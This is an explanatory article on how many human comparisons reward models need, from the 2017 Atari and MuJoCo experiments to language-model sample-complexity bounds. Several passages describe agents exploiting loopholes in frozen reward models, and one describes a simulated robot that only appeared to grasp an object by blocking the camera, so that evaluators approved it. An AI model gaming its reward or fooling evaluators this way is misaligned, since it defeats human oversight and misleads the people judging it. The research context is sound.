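# How much human feedback it takes to train a reward model, from Atari games to pretrained language models

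## What does a reward model learn from human comparisons, and why does their number matter?

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's behaviour in place of a person. People judge examples of behaviour, and the network learns from their judgments to score examples that nobody has judged. Researchers first used deep reward models to teach agents to play video games and move simulated robots, and developers of language models later adopted the method. Human judgments are scarcer than examples of behaviour, because computers can generate examples continuously while each judgment takes a person's time. Researchers have therefore spent years studying how many judgments a reward model needs and how to reduce that number.

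The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard vocabulary. The learning system, or agent, starts in some state of an environment, such as a particular arrangement of ships and missiles on a game screen. It takes an action and moves to a new state. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After every step the agent receives a reward, a single number, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

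An Atari game keeps score, and that score can serve as the reward. Most work that people want done has no score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives answering emails and running a business as examples, and notes that in such cases the objective exists only in the user's intentions. Those intentions are hard to write as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles eggs, where the formula would have to use only the robot's sensor readings. A simple formula that roughly captures the goal often produces an agent that scores well on the formula but does the task badly. People could demonstrate the task instead, but few can demonstrate how to steer a machine with dozens of joints and a body unlike a human's. They can usually still tell good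 movement from bad when they see it.

Having a person watch the agent and give out the reward directly would take too long, because deep reinforcement learning requires so much practice. Christiano and colleagues put it at hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their own Atari runs each lasted 50 million steps. At fifteen steps a second, the rate they used for their clips, one run of one game is roughly 930 hours of play. Watching it all would take a person close to four months of eight-hour days, weekends included.

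### Acting, comparing, fitting, training

They solved this by having people judge under 1% of the behaviour and letting a reward model score the rest. Three processes run side by side. In the first, the policy plays, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total score from the reward model. In the second, the software cuts pairs of short clips, or segments, from that play and shows them to a person, who marks one as better, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair. Each answer is one comparison, also called a preference label or label. In the third, the reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and its updated scores go back to the policy.

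People keep comparing clips while the policy trains, which is called online feedback. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that its early version never did, and a reward model trained only on early clips has no basis for scoring them. Leike and colleagues add that agents learn to exploit a reward model once it is frozen, because nobody corrects the loopholes they find.

### From a choice to a score

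A person comparing two clips chooses the one they prefer but doesn't score either. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects such choices to scores by turning the difference between two scores into a probability that one option wins. The Elo rating in chess is closely related and uses the gap between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

The reward model gives every step in a segment a score. Write *R*₁ for the sum of the scores over the first segment and *R*₂ for the sum over the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

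$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Training then pushes the scores toward values that make the recorded choices likely. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, a penalty added up over all the comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1) \,\right]$$

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose the first segment, the values are swapped if they chose the second, and both are one half for a tie.

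Suppose the reward model assigns the first segment a total of 2 and the second a total of 1. The formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a person will prefer the first. If the person does, the loss on this comparison is 0.31. If the person picks the second, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong, because its size depends on the prediction error, which is 0.73 instead of 0.27. Either way, the correction raises the preferred segment's total and lowers the other's.

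Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so totals of 102 and 101 give the same probability as totals of 2 and 1. The reward model therefore learns which of two clips is better, but not whether either is good. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues shift and rescale the scores before the policy trains on them. Each label also covers a whole clip, twenty-five steps in the Atari experiments, without showing which steps led to the preference. The network can learn this only from what the winning clips have in common across many comparisons.

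People also misclick. Under the plain formula, a single wrong answer on a pair whose totals differ by 10 would produce a loss of about 10, enough to distort the scores badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the predicted probability in the worked example only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.71, but reduces the loss for the misclick from about 10 to about 3.

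### Small tasks, small numbers

People were training agents with human feedback well before 2017. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had trainers watch an agent act and press one key to approve or another to disapprove. Their system, TAMER, fitted a linear model to the key presses and chose the action the model rated highest. Nine people used it to teach Tetris, and by the third game their agents cleared about 66 lines a game. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used comparisons of short clips on four small control problems, though the judge was a program that already knew the target policy. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) proposed that an expert rank each new attempt against the best one so far. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn competent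 policies for driving an underpowered car up a hill and for a cancer-treatment test problem. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), the same group claimed to need only a handful of interactions.

These numbers are so low partly because there was little to learn. According to Christiano and colleagues, the continuous tasks used by Akrour's group had four degrees of freedom, and the reward could be a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. Learning such a reward means finding a few weights, which takes few comparisons. A deep network that reads raw game screens starts without such features, and the 2017 experiments used hundreds to thousands of comparisons instead of dozens.

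### Labels, hours and money

Christiano and colleagues estimate that their 2017 experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues' work but less than ten times as much human time. Akrour and colleagues asked for judgments of whole runs, whereas the contractors in 2017 watched clips of one or two seconds and answered in three to five seconds. Feedback efficiency, the performance reached for a given amount of feedback, therefore fell much less when measured in hours than in labels, and the 2017 tasks were far harder.

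The feedback budget of a training run, meaning all the human feedback used in it, can be measured in labels, hours or money, none of which is the natural unit. Labels are the easiest to count and the most common in published results. Hours measure the work people actually contribute. Only money, which is hours multiplied by a wage, can be added to the cost of computing. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues converted 5,000 labels to about five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the day of computing that the run required.

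For a fixed task, fixed clips and a fixed group of judges, the three counts rise and fall together, but they can diverge if any of those changes. Clip length is the best documented case. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned significantly more per clip from longer clips, but significantly less per frame. Even a very short clip takes a person a moment to understand, and for longer clips judging time grows roughly in proportion to length. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 clips that take four seconds each to judge train the model as well as 700 longer clips that take eight seconds each, the longer clips save 300 labels but add about 27 minutes of judging time. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which judging time still grew in proportion to length.

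The cost also depends on wages. Those five hours would cost $500 if the judge were a specialist paid $100 an hour, even though the number of labels and hours would be the same. Leike and colleagues make a similar point when they compare reward modeling with imitation, where the agent copies a person. They observe that non-experts can often judge a task that only experts can demonstrate, and that expert data might be much more expensive. They don't guess which approach needs more data.

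### The 2018 agenda

Christiano and colleagues compared $36 of labour with $25 of computing and concluded that further savings in feedback were already reaching diminishing returns. A year later, three of the same researchers, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, co-wrote a paper that listed "amount of feedback" first among five obstacles to the whole approach. The earlier conclusion held for two-second game clips that contractors could judge after playing the game themselves for five minutes, whereas the 2018 paper was about software engineering and running a business.

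"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" is a research agenda with no new experiments. It uses the term reward modeling for learning what the user wants and then training a policy to achieve it, and it discusses five obstacles to scaling this method to complex, general tasks. The first is the amount of feedback needed. The other four are feedback that comes from the wrong situations, agents that find loopholes in the reward model, outcomes too harmful to allow even once, and policies that behave badly despite a correct reward. The paper treats cost as a safety concern as well as a practical one, because developers have an incentive to build agents that don't follow their users' intentions if those agents cost less to build.

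Leike and colleagues point out that with unlimited judgments from the right distribution and a large enough model, learning the correct reward is trivial, because the model could be a lookup table with an entry for every situation. No real project could collect that many judgments. The reward model in the Atari experiments took in four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers at a time, and a table of every possible input would be too large to build. So the reward model has to generalize from the situations people judged to those no one did. For Leike and colleagues, how much feedback is enough depends on how well it does this.

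A contractor comparing clips of the shooting game BeamRider might prefer one in which the player's ship destroys an enemy on the left of the screen. If the network learns from this label that destroying enemies is good, it can also correctly score clips in which the enemy is on the right, in the middle, or in the next wave. If it only learns to give a high score to a certain patch of pixels on the left, it will need a new label for each of those cases. The contractor does the same work either way, so the difference comes entirely from how the network represented the screen before the comparison.

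The agenda therefore conjectures that an agent effective at sufficiently broad real-world tasks may have had to learn high-level concepts such as theory of mind, cooperation, fairness and models of the self. If those concepts are close to what a user wants to convey, the user need only point to them, which could take far less effort than teaching them from scratch. Alignment might then get easier as agents become more capable, at least in the amount of feedback it requires. One possible source of such knowledge is the large stock of video and prose that people have already produced. People could annotate this material, which the agenda estimates would cost about $50 million for the 500,000 hours of feature-length films on the Internet Movie Database. Alternatively, a network could learn from it through unsupervised pretraining, which requires no human judgments.

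Leike and colleagues offer the conjecture as a possibility and immediately add a caution. Every learning system has inductive biases, built-in tendencies to generalize in one way rather than another, and a network's may not match a person's. Their evidence is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a network gets it badly wrong where a human would not. They later give a more ordinary case. Many networks use a type of unit that continues in a straight line beyond the range of the training data, so a reward model built from such units would send its estimates toward plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs, which no person would do. More labels of the usual sort would not obviously help, and they suggest that the model may need the right inductive bias as well as a lot of data. Some remedies would even increase the amount of data needed. They warn that training the reward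 model on deliberately hostile inputs might require more data than anyone could practically collect.

Both claims could be true of one system. A reward model with broad concepts might need only a few labels to agree with people on familiar behaviour, yet still misjudge behaviour where its concepts differ from theirs. A researcher who stops counting labels once the model agrees with people on ordinary examples will therefore record a large saving, even if the model misjudges unusual ones. Those errors matter because reinforcement learning steers the policy toward any behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, however unusual it is.

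## How much human feedback did the first deep reinforcement learning experiments use?

Christiano and colleagues tried their method on fifteen standard tasks and three of their own. Eight of the standard tasks used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Two of these robots had to balance a pole, one had to reach a dot with its arm, and five had to hop, walk, swim or run to the right. The other seven tasks were Atari games. All fifteen come with a reward function written by programmers, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to grade its policies. They hoped to perform nearly as well as an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that receives the true reward at every step.

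The researchers also removed other clues to the goal. The usual versions of these tasks end an episode when the robot falls over or the player dies, which reveals part of what the task requires. The researchers let the robots continue after a fall and added a penalty for falling to the hidden reward, and they stopped telling the Atari agents when a life or a game had ended. They blacked out the score on all seven games, as well as the count of enemy ships on BeamRider and the speedometer on Enduro, a driving game. The label counts therefore measure how many labels it takes to convey a task through comparisons alone. The researchers also dropped the penalty for large joint torques from the standard robot rewards, which made the judges' work easier because torque isn't visible in a video.

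### The label budgets

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on synthetic labels. A program added up the hidden reward over each clip and picked the clip with the higher total, or called a tie. These labels cost nothing, so the researchers could try several label budgets and repeat each run. The last column below multiplies each budget of human labels by the three to five seconds that contractors took per answer on average.

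| Task | Human labels | Synthetic labels | Who judged | Judging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | 350, 700 or 1,400 per task | Contractors; an author for two tasks | 35 to 58 minutes |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | 3,300 or 5,500 per game (see below) | Contractors | 4.6 to 7.6 hours |
| Backflips by the one-legged Hopper robot | 900 | None | Authors | 45 to 75 minutes |
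| Half-Cheetah robot moving on one leg | 800 | None | Authors | 40 to 67 minutes |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | None | Authors | 1.1 to 1.8 hours |

Christiano and colleagues give the synthetic label budgets for Atari as 350, 700 and 1,400, the same as for the robots, but they probably copied these numbers from the robot paragraph by mistake. A few lines later, they report that agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on two games "even with only 3,300 such labels". They also compare the human runs, which used 5,500 labels, with synthetic runs that used 40% fewer, or 3,300. Their Atari ablations used 5,500 synthetic labels.

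Christiano and colleagues say that each human run took between 30 minutes and five hours. Giving 5,500 labels in five hours means answering every 3.3 seconds, so their upper figure fits only the fast end of the range of response times. Their introduction gives a minimum of fifteen minutes, which matches none of the human budgets because it allows only 300 labels at three seconds each. Their cost estimate of 5,000 labels in five hours works out at 3.6 seconds a label. At that speed, the roughly 47,000 labels for all the human runs in the table would have taken about 47 hours.

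### How the contractors worked

The researchers gave the contractors one or two sentences describing each task and a short guide to what counted as good. On Hopper, the contractors were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, using its height as a tiebreaker. On BeamRider, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. They were to judge only what they saw in the clip and ignore how the agent had got there. The 700 comparisons for Hopper thus taught the network a rule that the researchers had already written down in a few lines.

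Robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot. Atari clips lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The researchers collected a quarter of the robot labels, 175 out of 700, on the random movements of an untrained policy. On Atari, they collected 500 labels this way and trained the reward model on them for 200 passes before reinforcement learning began, because a policy that is first trained on the scores of an untrained reward model may never recover.

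After that they asked for labels at a steadily falling rate. On Atari, the rate after *T* frames was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

so it had fallen by half after five million frames. Counting one frame per step, it ended the run at one-eleventh of its starting value, and half of the 5,000 labels left after the initial batch would have arrived in the first 12 million of the 50 million steps. The schedule is a compromise between giving the policy a usable goal from the start and keeping labels back to correct the reward model later. Human runs followed it only roughly because contractors worked at uneven speeds, and one who departed from the schedule left visible irregularities in Hopper's progress.

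The Atari reward model trained on a buffer of the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight. By the end of a run, 2,500 of the 5,500 labels had dropped out. The 5,500 figure is therefore the number of labels needed over the whole course of training, and a reward model for the finished policy alone might need fewer.

### How much of the agent's behaviour did people see?

Christiano and colleagues' best-known figure is that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. This holds for Atari, where each comparison shows two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55%. The abstract of their paper on the conference's website gives a lower figure, "about 0.1%", as does *Learning through human feedback*, a 2017 post by Leike, Martic and Legg on the website of DeepMind, the AI laboratory where they worked. On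 an Atari run, 0.1% would be only 1,000 comparisons.

People saw a larger share of the agent's experience for the new behaviours. The backflip took 900 comparisons, or 45 minutes of video if nobody saw a clip twice. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), puts the robot's total experience at about 70 hours, so people saw about 1.1% of it. The Enduro variant took about 1,300 comparisons over 4 million frames. People saw 1.6% of that experience if each frame is one step, and four times as much if the researchers were counting raw game frames, since the agent acts only on every fourth frame.

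These percentages are a poor measure of how much feedback a task needs, because training the same policy for twice as long halves the percentage without reducing the number of labels. Christiano and colleagues also claim to have reduced the amount of interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude, but the size of the reduction depends on what one counts. In an Atari run, the policy took about 180 steps for every step a person saw and about 9,000 for every answer a person gave.

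### Simulated robots

With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks, although training was less stable and results varied more. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This is odd because each synthetic label is computed from the true reward and records only which clip had the higher total, not by how much or at which steps the reward was earned.

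Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it gave the policy more useful feedback before it succeeded. Their reward model gives a positive score to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward, so a policy can learn from the steps leading to a success as well as from the success itself.

The peer reviewers of Christiano and colleagues' paper disagreed about this explanation. One similarly suggested that people judge a clip partly by where it is heading, which would itself shape the reward. Another expected synthetic labels to do strictly worse than the true reward, found the explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. In the proceedings version, Christiano and colleagues allow that the gain might also come from changes in the relative scale of the rewards or from a setting that encouraged the policy to explore.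 If so, part of the gain came from the training setup rather than the labels.

Some evidence for shaping comes from Matthew Rahtz, a programmer who rebuilt the system as a side project and published the code as *learning from human preferences*. His notes on the code describe a reward model trained on synthetic labels for Pong, a table-tennis game that awards a point only when a player misses the ball. He had the impression from a graph that the learned reward rose a little whenever the agent hit the ball.

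### Atari games

Atari was harder, and the results varied widely between games. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic labels came close to that level but learned more slowly. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout they never matched it, but they often cleared the first level of SpaceInvaders and scored 20 on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

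Human labels generally gave results similar to or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels. They often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels, so 5,500 human labels matched about 3,300 error-free synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because contractors made errors, judged the same game differently, or worked at uneven speeds, which could concentrate the labels in a narrow part of the game.

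Two games depart from this pattern. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, although agents trained on synthetic labels eventually did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues think that short clips of Qbert may be confusing to judge. On Enduro, the agent trained on human labels outperformed the standard algorithm trained on the true reward. The game rewards the player for passing cars, and an agent that starts by acting at random hardly ever passes one, so it has little to learn from. The contractors rewarded any progress toward passing.

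The researchers' accounts of the failures differ. In their 2017 post, Leike and colleagues write that the system failed to work at all on a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout. Christiano and colleagues write that it improved substantially on Breakout but fell short of the target. They are describing the synthetic runs, which may explain part of the difference.

### How well do synthetic labels stand in for people?

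On the robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels did significantly better. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this hint proved useful. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

These ratios are loose estimates because each human result comes from a single run, whereas the synthetic curves average five runs on the robots and three on Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot from run to run. In his essay *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) reports that settings he had thought reliable for moving a dot to the centre of a square succeeded in only one of three repeated runs.

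Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested more carefully whether a program can replace human labellers. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using 1,000 labels per task in ten rounds of 100. One set of policies learned from a program's labels and the other from a crowd's. They scored each policy's return as a fraction of the return from a policy trained on the true reward, and averaged the scores over ten repetitions.

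In the first round, people and a program labeled the same clips of mostly formless movement. After that round, policies trained with human labels scored higher than those trained with the program's synthetic labels, at 0.66 against 0.54 on standing and 0.87 against 0.69 on walking. The two groups then progressed almost identically until the last round. From there on, the policies with human labels averaged lower, at 0.61 against 0.96 on standing, 0.80 against 0.91 on walking, and 0.53 against 0.60 on running. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to tell which clip is better once both look much like the goal, while the program can still detect a tiny difference in reward.

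The crowd labels in this experiment were also unusually good, because Metcalf and colleagues had fifty people judge every pair and took the majority answer. They sent out 200 pairs a round to be sure of having 100 usable ones, so 1,000 labels per task required about 100,000 individual answers. They found people most useful at the start, which is when Christiano and colleagues had asked for labels most often in 2017, though for a different reason.

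### Behaviours without a reward function

Christiano and colleagues also tried three tasks that have no programmed reward. They taught the Hopper robot to do repeated backflips and land upright, and Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, to move forward on one leg. Each of these two took less than an hour of judging. In Enduro, about 1,300 labels produced a car that stayed almost exactly level with the others for much of the time, though changes in the background disrupted its driving. Because these tasks have no true reward to check against, the evidence is a description and videos.

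The backflip allows a rough comparison with writing the reward by hand. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same robot, and OpenAI describes the resulting flip as much less elegant than the one trained on human feedback. The researchers' expertise helped with both methods. They judged all three new behaviours themselves, knowing exactly what they wanted and how the algorithm worked, so the results don't show how many labels an outsider would have needed.

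Rahtz repeated the Enduro experiment with his own judgments, on a version of the game in which the weather doesn't change. Collecting the first 500 labels took him about an hour, or roughly seven seconds each, twice as long as the contractors took. He names labelling speed as the main bottleneck. He also points out that by the end the labels cover nearly every position the car can take on the track. He therefore questions how much of the success in such simple settings comes from generalization rather than memorizing examples. If it is mostly memorization, the count of 1,300 gives little idea of how many labels a task with many more situations would need.

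### Which parts of the design saved labels?

Christiano and colleagues ran six ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to measure its contribution. They used 700 synthetic labels per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. A program produced these labels, so the ablations measure how much the network learned from each kind of label, but not how hard each kind would be for a person to give.

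One ablation replaced the robot clips with single steps. Performance changed a great deal, and the researchers estimate that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. They couldn't run this test on Atari because the reward model there takes four successive frames as input. In early experiments, cutting clips below one or two seconds made no significant difference to how long people took to judge them.

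Another ablation used a single reward model. The full system trains an ensemble of three, each on its own random sample of the labels, and averages their scores. It also uses the ensemble to choose which clips to show, by looking for pairs on which the three models' predictions disagree. This doesn't work with one model, so the single-model runs used random pairs. The fair comparison is with the runs that kept three models but picked pairs at random, which in some tasks did better than picking by disagreement. Christiano and colleagues don't discuss the single-model result in their text. Rahtz used one model, random pairs and a constant label rate, and still got Pong to work with synthetic labels and Enduro with his own.

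With so few labels, a network can memorize them instead of learning a rule. To guard against this, the full system withholds about 37% of the labels from each model as a test set. If a model does much worse on those than on the labels it trained on, the software strengthens a penalty on large weights. Another ablation removed this penalty and kept only dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Rahtz also used dropout alone.

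Christiano and colleagues then tested whether the reward model learned better from comparisons or from exact scores. Instead of telling the model which of two clips was better, the program gave it each clip's exact total reward to predict. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though a number contains more information than a choice. The likely reason is that reward totals vary enormously in size, which makes them hard to predict, whereas a comparison depends only on which total is larger. On Atari, where the researchers had already reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label consistently worked better. Comparisons have another advantage when people provide the labels, because the researchers found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them.

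The remaining ablation used only labels from the start of training, and its poor results are the main evidence for collecting feedback online.

### Thirty-six dollars of labour and twenty-five of computing

Christiano and colleagues' remark about diminishing returns rests on a simple product:

$$\text{labour cost} = \text{labels} \times \text{hours per label} \times \text{hourly wage}$$

At 3.6 seconds per label and the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 5,000 labels cost about $36. Computing is estimated to take one day on a rented machine with a single graphics processor, which costs about $25 at roughly $700 a month. Paying someone the same wage to watch all 930 hours of an Atari run would cost about $6,700, so the reward model cut that expense by more than 99%. A method that needed no labels would only reduce the cost of a run from $61 to $25.

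This is convincing for one successful run of an Atari game, but the researchers didn't all draw the same lesson from it. In a post that month, Leike and colleagues wrote that the number of clip pairs, several hundred to several thousand, "will need to be reduced" before the method could apply to real-world problems. OpenAI promised further work toward the same goal. In the conference proceedings, Christiano and colleagues' conclusion includes neither the remark about diminishing returns nor the cost estimate. Researchers also kept trying to reduce the feedback needed on Atari. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added expert demonstrations to the comparisons.

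The estimate covers only one run, and research takes many. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing over eight months to get three small tasks working, and he recommends repeating every run with different random seeds. If each repetition needs fresh human labels, labour grows along with computing, and somebody has to be available to judge while the policy trains. Reusing saved labels cut his Enduro run from two and a half hours to half an hour. The 2017 experiments seem to have faced the same constraint. Christiano and colleagues ran three to five repetitions with synthetic labels but only one with people, and an author judged two of the robot tasks because time was short. Metcalf and colleagues report that most later research on this kind of training relies on synthetic labels because collecting human ones takes so much effort.

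Beyond games, the number of labels, the time each one takes and the hourly pay can all grow. Suppose a specialist paid $100 an hour needs half an hour to compare two technical reports. The same 5,000 labels would cost $250,000, and a method that halved their number would save $125,000 instead of $18. The 2017 figures don't rule out costs this high, because on almost every task, with the likely exception of Qbert, an untrained person could tell within seconds which clip was better. They also give no reason to expect that 5,000 labels would be enough.

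More human feedback doesn't help when evaluators can't see what they need to judge. That may be what happened on Qbert, where the agent failed to learn to beat the first level from 5,500 human labels. OpenAI describes a clearer case, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced this behavior. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

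## How much can one comparison tell a reward model?

A person comparing two clips gives one of two answers, so each comparison carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. It carries a full bit only if the reward model could not have predicted the answer better than chance and the person makes no mistake. If the model already gives one clip a 99% chance of being preferred, the answer carries about 0.08 bits on average.

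Christiano and colleagues' allowance for one random answer in ten amounts to an error rate of 5%, since a random answer is right half the time. If errors strike every pair equally often, the most that a label can carry at an error rate *e* is

$$\text{bits per label} = 1 - e\log_2\frac{1}{e} - (1-e)\log_2\frac{1}{1-e}$$

At 5% this comes to about 0.71 bits. The 5,500 labels of an Atari run therefore carried at most about 3,900 bits, the storage that 490 letters of plain text take up. (Ties add a third answer, which would raise the ceiling somewhat.)

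A 5% error rate removes 29% of the information because nobody knows which labels are wrong, so every label becomes a little doubtful. If the contractors had pressed "can't tell" whenever they would otherwise have answered at random, the software would have discarded 10% of the answers and the rest would have kept their full bit, for an average of 0.9 bits per question.

Even 3,900 bits is a lot for specifying a goal. Picking one goal out of a million takes 20 bits, or about 28 labels at 0.71 bits each. The 2017 experiments needed far more labels because the network didn't start with a list of a million goals, and because many of the comparisons overlapped with ones that people had already labeled. The bit count is an upper limit on how much information the labels can provide, and ordinary training gets much less from them.

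### What disagreement between labellers implies

Developers seldom know the right answer to a comparison, so they can't measure the error rate directly, but they can have two people label the same pairs and count how often they agree. If each person errs independently at rate *e*, the probability that both are right or both are wrong, and so agree, is (1 − *e*)² + *e*². At an error rate of 16% this is 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, and each label carries about 0.37 bits. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of agreement.

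| Two labellers agree | Error rate of each | Most bits per label | Labels that carry as much as 1,000 error-free ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.70 | 1,400 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.49 | 2,000 |
| 73% | 16% | 0.37 | 2,700 |
| 60% | 28% | 0.15 | 6,700 |

The 2017 Atari results fit this scale reasonably well, since each human label was often worth about 0.6 synthetic labels. An 8% error rate would be enough to explain that, though errors may not be the only cause.

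Agreement between labellers is an imperfect guide to error because the calculation assumes they make mistakes independently. The evaluators who approved the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object could all have agreed and still been wrong. Mistakes also tend to be concentrated on hard pairs. If half of all pairs are obvious and labellers choose at random on the other half, two labellers agree 75% of the time and a label carries half a bit on average. It would carry 0.40 bits if the same disagreement were spread evenly over all pairs.

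The Bradley–Terry model predicts that labels are less reliable when two clips are close in quality. When the clips' true total rewards differ by 1, it predicts that people choose the worse clip 27% of the time, so a label carries only about 0.16 bits of information about which clip is better. At a difference of 5, a label carries about 0.94 bits.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound how much true reward a policy loses if it always picks the response with the highest score. With no assumption about how clear people's preferences are, halving the bound requires cutting the reward model's squared error to an eighth. When the best response nearly always wins by a wide margin, halving the squared error is nearly enough, because small mistakes in the scores do no harm if the best response still scores highest.

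### Four times the labels for half the error

The limit from counting bits applies to any method. Predicting how fast an actual reward model improves with more labels requires an assumption about the reward. Statisticians usually assume it is linear, meaning a weighted sum of *d* features, where a feature is a number that describes the behaviour. The reward model is given the features and has to learn the weights.

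Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this case for language models, where a labeller compares two responses to the same prompt. They fitted the weights with the usual cross-entropy loss. With *n* comparisons, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the weights is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

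where *C* is a constant that depends on the scale of the rewards. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many. Averages behave the same way. Ask 100 people a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, and the result is typically off by 5 percentage points, and it takes 400 people to bring that down to 2.5. With *d* weights to learn, each one gets only its share of the evidence, which is why *d* sits above *n* in the formula.

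Halving the error on 512 weights takes one more binary digit for each, or 512 bits in all, yet a project that has already used 5,000 labels would need 15,000 more to do it. So many are needed because the later labels mostly repeat what the earlier ones established, and what remains unpredictable in them is largely human noise. Choosing better questions can avoid some of this waste.

Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes that people answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, that the features are fixed before labelling begins, and that rewards stay within a known range. The range matters because *C* grows exponentially with it. When one response is far better, everyone picks it, and the label no longer shows how much better it is. Wide gaps in reward make the exact weights harder to learn, although Luo and colleagues found that they make it easier to choose the right response. Because the proof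 leaves part of *C* unspecified, it shows how the number of labels must grow but can't be used to predict that an Atari game will take 5,500 labels.

### What *d* stands for in a deep network

Zhu and colleagues remove the last layer of a pretrained language model and use the remaining network's outputs as features. Here *d* is the number of these features, not the number of weights in the network, which is in the millions or more. People's comparisons train only a new last layer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes such a reward model, with a last layer of about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model.

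For the same accuracy, the number of labels grows in proportion to *d*. A reward model that put one weight on each of the 28,224 numbers in the Atari input would need about 55 times as many labels as one with 512 features. An agent trained on it would also play badly, because a fixed weight on a single pixel can't represent that destroying an enemy is good. A network that already detects a destroyed enemy anywhere on the screen needs only one weight for it. A network can learn such features without human judgments, so a good representation lowers *d* without requiring more labels.

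Comparing two responses removes the features that are the same for both. Prompt difficulty, for example, cancels when the model subtracts one score from the other. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove a related result for numerical ratings, though not for choices. If a linear model learns from the differences between ratings of responses to one prompt, its error depends on the number of independent ways in which those responses differ, which can be smaller than *d*.

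A small *d* helps only if the features include what people care about. A reward model whose features describe only length and politeness will never learn to reward accuracy, however many labels it gets. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that some choice of weights reproduces the true reward. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) still makes that assumption for a fixed representation and defends it as close to common practice.

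In practice, though, reward models often learn their features during training. The 2017 reward model learned them from the comparisons themselves, and OpenAI adjusted the whole network when it trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a language model trained on human rankings. Zhu and colleagues extended their bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term that doesn't shrink with more labels. They leave open how to remove it.

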